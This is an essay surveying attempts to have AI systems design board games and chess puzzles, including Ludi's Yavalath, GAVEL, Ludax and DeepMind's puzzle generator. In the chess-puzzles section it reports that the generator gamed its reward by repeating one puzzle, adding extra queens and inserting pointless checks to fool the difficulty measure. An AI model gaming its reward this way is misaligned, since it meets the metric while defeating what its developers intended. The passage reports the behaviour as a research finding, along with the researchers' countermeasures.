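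The hard part now is choosing what to reward, a problem Loukides saw in 2017. Rewarding the program for beating people would be irrelevant, because the aim is to evaluate the game. It is also unclear how to score originality. Any measure a computer can calculate invites shortcuts. For example, a program rewarded for the number of steps on the skill ladder could raise its score by turning every game into a best-of-three match.

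Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured something close to drama, which they call strategic tension. They had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each point on the board. Then they tried adding a stone at random, many times, and recorded which groups and disputed areas shifted together. Tension is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights.

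Random play produced the highest tension for most of the game. Among human Go players, novices produced more tension than masters, whereas in chess tension rises with skill. The measure is useful for comparing Go players, as the researchers intended, but a program that invented games to maximise it might produce confusing ones.

Human designers don't have a formula for beauty either. They try a game, notice that something is ugly or tedious, and change it. Perhaps a machine could learn to do the same from enough human reactions, without anyone having to define the goal precisely. Speaking about science in 2025, though, Hassabis said that taste and judgment would be among the hardest things for AI to model.

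### Who could judge a new game

In 2022, Fridman suggested testing a new game's depth by having a program learn it from scratch and seeing how long the program keeps improving. AlphaZero mastered chess within a day, so a company with enough computers could probably test a promising game in days. Improvement over a long period would be encouraging, but it might come from patterns that no human could see. In *Depth and Design* (2018), the game designer Raph Koster hoped that computers could help designers make good games, but he thought people should be the final judges, writing that his "final platform is humans, not silicon."

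Strong play may be the wrong thing to study. According to slides from Ludii, a project that uses computers to model traditional games, the games people pass on are those with strategies that are easy to find, because such games are easy to teach and interesting to play. This fits Thompson's point about clarity, since even a game with a hundred levels of strategy could die out if beginners can't find the first one.

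Researchers have made good progress in predicting beginners' reactions. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, created 121 two-player games related to tic-tac-toe, nearly all new to the participants. The games differed in the size of the board, the number of pieces needed in a row, the number of moves in a turn, and whether completing a line won or lost. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board, and estimated the chances of a draw and of a win for the first player. In another, 246 people rated how much fun the games would be, also without playing them first.

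The researchers compared these answers with a computer model of a novice. The model looks one move ahead and chooses with some randomness, giving more weight to moves that help its own line or block the opponent's. It simulates about six games before evaluating the real one. Its estimates explained 81% of the variation in people's judgments of who would win, about as well as half of the participants' judgments predicted the other half's. A stronger model, which looked about five moves ahead, explained only 65%.

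People disagreed more about fun, but three features of the imaginary games predicted it well. People preferred games that were balanced and unlikely to end in a draw, games in which a thoughtful player did much better than one who moved at random, and games that were fairly long without dragging on. Together these features explained 57% of the variation in ratings, close to the limit of about 60% that disagreement between participants set for any model. In the top-rated game, played on a 5-by-5 board, a player who got three in a row lost.

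A designer could use a model like this to discard thousands of dull games overnight, but not to show that a game is as good as Go. Hassabis wants a game that is still interesting after a lifetime of study, but the model predicts first impressions, and its novice version predicted the fun ratings better than its expert version did. Collins and colleagues also leave open whether their approach would work for games as complex as Go or chess.

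People's willingness to keep playing a game may be better evidence than their ratings. In a further experiment, 302 people played a selection of the games against each other, and either player could offer a draw. Players turned down 59 of the 142 offers. They were somewhat more willing to play on, even with slightly worse prospects, when people had rated the game as fun. But each person played each game only once, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would come back to a game a year later.

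Lasting interest takes much longer to establish. Lantz and colleagues list the signs of a deep game as a large community of dedicated players, lifelong improvement, and a vast body of strategic knowledge, none of which a new game has. Thompson mentions two modern games, Star and Poly-Y, that might be as deep as Go, but too few people played them for anyone to measure their depth. It can also be hard to tell whether a new game is hopelessly opaque or its strategy will become clearer with experience. Robert Abbott lost interest in Ultima, a chess variant he invented, because he found it opaque, though other players still defended it.

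People have studied Go for thousands of years, and the way professionals play it is still changing. Cerioli and colleagues found that tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008 as Go programs improved, and peaked in the years just after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals were learning to leave more of the board unsettled. No trial of a new game could reveal that kind of depth in advance.

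Hassabis could settle for an earlier verdict. He told Fridman in 2025 that he would have world experts go through the workings of a new theory of physics and validate them. Strong players of several games could similarly study a machine's game for a few months, with help from programs trained to play it. They could probably say whether it was beautiful and whether they were still learning. But until many more people had studied it, they could only predict whether it was "as worthy of study as Go".

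## Games designed by AI systems

Programs have generated board games since the early 1990s, and people have bought and played a few of them. In *Rules and mechanics*, Nelson, Togelius and colleagues trace the idea back to METAGAME, Barney Pell's program, which assembled chess-like games by picking rules at random from a list. Pell only wanted unfamiliar games for testing game-playing programs, so METAGAME checked whether the games were playable but not whether they were good. Hom and Marks later had computer players play new chess variants and rejected those that favored one player.

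### Ludi and Yavalath

Cameron Browne, who also wrote the paper on elegance and shibui, went much further with a program called Ludi. He wrote it for a PhD he did in his spare time while working as a programmer. In *Brief Interview with Dr. Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018), he said the idea came from writing a book about connection games. He had noticed that many of them combined the same few rules in different ways, which a computer could also do.

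Browne supplied a game description language with over 200 keywords, each standing for a rule or a piece of equipment, and a starting population of 79 existing games. Ludi then bred new games by picking two fairly good parents, swapping parts of their rules, making some random changes, and discarding any offspring that broke the language's grammar. Breeding a game took milliseconds, but testing one took several minutes to hours because Ludi had to play it against itself many times.

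The first test removed games that usually ended in draws, favoured one side, or were too short or too long. About 98% failed, according to Browne's *Evolutionary Game Design*. Ludi scored the rest on subtler qualities, such as drama, which it measured by how long the eventual winner had been behind. Browne had started with 57 measures and compared them with people's rankings of existing games. None of the measures he calculated from the written rules alone was useful.

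Ludi evaluated 1,389 new games on three ordinary desktop computers in one or two weeks (accounts differ). Nineteen were playable, and Nelson and colleagues, including Browne, consider two of them exceptional.

Yavalath was the more successful game. Players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board with five cells along each side. Four in a row wins, but a player who makes three in a row without also making four loses. Most of the tactics come from the second rule. If White threatens to complete a line of four, Black has to block, but loses if the blocking stone completes a line of three black stones. Players can therefore force each other's moves for several turns, and a forced reply sometimes creates a new threat.

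The game also had a serious flaw, because White can force a win by building a small triangle of three stones if allowed to start anywhere. Nobody noticed this until 2011, after hundreds and possibly thousands of games (Browne, *Yavalath*, 2011). The flaw did little harm because people had already added a swap rule, which discourages White from opening too strongly by letting Black take over White's first stone. Browne thinks it may be just as well that Ludi played too weakly to find the triangle, since it would otherwise have rejected Yavalath as unfair.

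The Spanish company Nestorgames published Yavalath in 2009 and advertised it as computer-designed. In August 2011 it ranked 99th of 4,365 abstract games on the website BoardGameGeek, ahead of backgammon and checkers. Browne points out that the ranking reflects ratings by people who had tried the game, not its popularity, and people who seek out a small publisher's abstract game are probably inclined to like it. An online tournament that year attracted 32 players from a dozen countries. SIGEVO's *Computer designed board game wins 2012 Humies* reports that Yavalath also won a prize for evolutionary computing that competes with human work.

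Designers also took an interest. One of them, Dieter Stein, had tried a similar idea but never found rules that worked. Others have since designed at least six games around the principle of winning with one number and losing with one fewer. But Nelson and colleagues say designers didn't feel threatened by a program that produced such lightweight games. Yavalath easily meets Hassabis's condition that a game should take five minutes to learn, but there is little sign that it would take a lifetime to master.

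Ludi's other published game, Ndengrod, is deeper. Players need five in a row to win and can capture surrounded stones, as in Go. Go needs a rule against immediately repeating a position, but Ndengrod works well without one because its cells are hexagons. Browne didn't know about this effect of hexagonal cells when he wrote Ludi. The game was published as Pentalath, on Yavalath's board so that the two could be sold as a set. Players later found that it was better on Ludi's original board.

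Ludi also came close to rediscovering Gonnect, which Nelson and colleagues call one of the very best connection games. In Ludi's game Lammothm, players capture stones as in Go and try to connect opposite sides of the board. It would have been Gonnect if stones didn't also connect diagonally, which nearly ruined the game. A human designer would probably have tried removing the diagonal connections, but Ludi's random changes never included that.

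### Testing chess variants with AlphaZero

A program can help with game design without inventing anything. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to assess versions of chess that people had proposed. One was chess without castling, which the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik had written about in 2019. AlphaZero lets researchers see what strong play in a variant looks like before any person has mastered it.

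This is close to the overnight testing tool Hassabis described in 2022. A player of AlphaZero's strength would very likely have found Yavalath's winning opening too. But people proposed the rules and used the program to see what followed from them.

### GAVEL

*GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) combined evolution with a language model. It used the game description language of Ludii, Ludi's successor, in which people had already described more than 1,000 games.

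The researchers trained CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, to fill in missing pieces of the rules of 574 of these games. They kept another 14 games, including Hex, Othello and Yavalath, out of the training and used them as the starting population. To alter a game, GAVEL cut out a random part of its rules and had the model write a replacement. The model hadn't seen the 14 games in training, so it often wrote something different from the original. In a small trial, about half of the replacements restored the old rule, while 43% gave a new game that the computer could run.

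Evolution can easily fill a population with near-copies of one good design. To prevent this, GAVEL described each game by 510 features, such as the type of capture, and compressed them into a position on a map of 1,600 cells. A new game entered the map if its cell was empty or if it scored higher than the game already there. An unusual game could therefore survive without outscoring the best game overall.

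GAVEL scored games by playing them. Random players first tried each one 100 times, and GAVEL dropped it if one side won far too often or players rarely had a choice of moves. Tree-search players then played ten games. The final score combined six numbers between 0 and 1:

- how evenly matched the two sides were
- how many games avoided a draw
- how many games finished
- how often players had a choice of moves
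- how much of the board they used
- how often a tree-search player beat a random one, which the researchers called strategic depth

They combined these six numbers with a harmonic mean, which is six divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single bad result lowers it sharply. A game with five perfect scores of 1 and one of 0.1 gets 6/(5 + 10) = 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.85.

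This scoring would almost certainly have rejected Go. GAVEL declared any game a draw after 50 moves per player, and a typical game of Go lasts about twice as long. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that the limit excludes many potentially interesting games, but they needed it to keep testing practical. Their measure of strategic depth is also easy to score well on, because a tree-search player would usually beat a random one even at tic-tac-toe.

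Each run generated 4,500 altered games in about two days. On average, a run ended with 107 games scoring above 0.5, compared with 81 when the researchers instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o to modify the same starting games. About 22 of GAVEL's high-scoring games were in cells that no existing Ludii game occupied, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. That difference could be chance, since there were only three runs.

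A few evaluators who knew the Ludii collection then tried the most promising games. They singled out YavaGo, in which five in a row wins but four in a row loses, so a player has to make five by joining two shorter lines. Players also capture surrounded stones, as in Go. Todd and colleagues think the game may offer sophisticated strategy. It is close to a cross between Yavalath and Ndengrod, the two games that Ludi had produced 17 years earlier.

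The GAVEL researchers also liked Havabu, a connection game in which players may not play next to the opponent's last stone, and included HopThrough, a race in which pieces move only by hopping over one another. Many other games contained useless rules, such as dice that players never roll. The researchers wanted a larger study with players, and suggested that systems like GAVEL might work best alongside human designers, who are better at the small changes that make a promising game enjoyable.

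### Ludax and the coding of rules

Testing a game thoroughly requires playing it many times, so simulation speed matters. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game description language that runs on graphics processors. It simulated Hex up to about 450 times as fast as Ludii, but English draughts only about three times as fast. The team also used AlphaZero's method to train a program to play Reversi in about three hours on one processor.

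They then generated games in two ways. One method chose rules at random from those the grammar allowed. The other gave a language model the grammar and some example games and told it to invent a new game, starting simply and adding rules. Each request included a nonsensical name, such as "Outstanding Rainbow Spaniel", to encourage variety. The researchers generated 100 games at random and 100 with each of two language models, and compared them with ten existing games. A game counts as "interesting" if it scores above 0.4 on a version of GAVEL's scale.

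| Source of the games | Playable | Interesting | Median strategic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing games | 100% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Random rules | 4% | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 83% | 0.58 |
| LLaMa-4-17B | 82% | 42% | 0.68 |

Strategic depth here is the difference in win rate between a tree-search player that runs 100 simulations per move and one that runs 50. This is better than GAVEL's comparison with a random player because it measures how much extra thinking helps, as Lantz and colleagues recommend. But both players are weak, so the measure covers one step near the bottom of the strategy ladder. The playable LLaMa games scored slightly higher than a set that includes Hex and draughts, which is a reason to doubt the measure.

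Todd and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They didn't measure variety, and many of the 83 interesting games could be near-copies of one another. They also warn that their players would often miss good moves. Ludax covers fewer kinds of game than Ludii and doesn't cover card games.

Language models could also write games in ordinary programming languages, but in early 2025 they made many mistakes. In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had three models code 12 known games from written rules, with the names disguised (tic-tac-toe became "Peridot"). The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 20 of 36 programs completely right. All three usually left out the checkers rule that captures are compulsory. By September 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) could draw on 360 game environments generated from rules on Wikipedia.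 Neither project tried to invent games, but coding the rules no longer looks like the main obstacle to doing so.

### Attempts in 2026

Much of the recent work uses games for other purposes or adjusts existing ones. *GameSmith* (2026) generates games to train language models. One model writes the rules, another revises the game's program when it fails a test, and automatic checks filter the games. People supplied three templates, for placing pieces on a grid, betting, and negotiating over resources. The system produced hundreds of variants, which are useful if models learn from them, whether or not people would enjoy them.

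*RuleSmith* (2026) tunes the numbers in the rules of an existing game, in which an empire fights nomads. Language models play both sides, and the system looks for settings that minimise |*E* − 0.5| + |*N* − 0.5| + 0.5*D*, where *E* and *N* are the two sides' win rates and *D* is the draw rate. A game that each side wins half the time scores 0, the best possible score. If the empire wins 60% and the nomads 40%, the score is 0.2, and if every game is a draw, it is 1.5. People designed the game and chose the formula, which measures how fair the game is but doesn't measure whether it is fun to play.

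*CoBG* (2026) is closer to Hassabis's test. It designs, criticises and revises board game rulebooks, using a standard learned from players' reviews.

A limited search of research preprints found no game designed by a 2026 AI system that people play seriously. The search didn't cover board-game communities, where such a game would probably appear first.

### Chess puzzles

Google DeepMind has had more success with creative work within fixed rules. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, October 2025) describes a system that composes chess positions with a single surprising solution. Hassabis gave the team feedback.

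Researchers first trained a model on chess puzzles from the website Lichess. They then rewarded it for generating legal positions in which one move was far better than any other and hard to see. They measured how hard the move was to see by how far the chess program Stockfish had to search before settling on it, and tuned this measure on 84 positions that people had sorted by hand. The share of generated positions with such a move rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the Lichess collection.

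The model also exploited loopholes by repeating one successful puzzle, adding extra queens, and letting the defender give pointless checks that made a position harder for Stockfish but no more interesting. The researchers added rules against the first two, but concluded that people still had to judge creativity.

Eight strong players rated ten chess puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. Their average creativity ratings were 2.48 for a booklet of AI puzzles, 2.39 for puzzles from chess books, 2.10 for AI puzzles selected automatically by the system, and 1.70 for Lichess puzzles. Experienced players had picked the booklet's puzzles from the system's best output, so its narrow lead over the books is partly due to human selection.

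Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, also praised the booklet's creativity and beauty. Avni and Levitt were not entirely independent judges, since the researchers had based their ideas of creativity partly on books the two had written.

### Where the systems fall on Hassabis's levels

The chess puzzles are a clear case of extrapolation. They go beyond interpolation because training made surprising puzzles more common than they were in the examples the model learned from, but they fall short of the highest level because people supplied both the rules of chess and the reward. AlphaZero's work on chess variants and RuleSmith's balancing are also extrapolation at most. Boardwalk's models translated rules, so they don't really belong on the scale.

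Ludi is harder to place, but extrapolation seems a better description than invention, because Browne supplied every rule it could use and every measure of quality. Taken literally, Hassabis's definition of invention would put Ludi at his highest level, since it produced a new game, Yavalath, in 2007 on three desktop computers. The best argument for placing it higher than extrapolation is that Yavalath gave designers an idea they went on to use. Halina's reading of Boden, in which changing how a community thinks can count as transformation, would support this, although the change was small, amounting to a handful of related games.

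GAVEL also extrapolated. Selection pushed it towards kinds of game that didn't exist yet, but the researchers chose the language and the scoring. It could arguably be placed lower, because its model learned to write the rule a human designer would have written, and its three showcased games are all variants of known ones.

The language models in the Ludax experiment were probably interpolating. They took some games as input and produced another, with no selection afterwards, much like a model that draws a cat on request. But they came closer to invention than Ludi in one respect, because they had no score to maximise while designing, so any standard for what makes a good game had to come from their training. GameSmith's designer has less freedom because it works from templates.

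CoBG could make the distinction even less clear. Its standard for a good game comes from people, which suggests extrapolation, but human designers also learn their taste from other players. If a system learned from reviews and then made a good game unlike anything the reviewers had played, it would be hard to say that the reviewers had supplied the standard.
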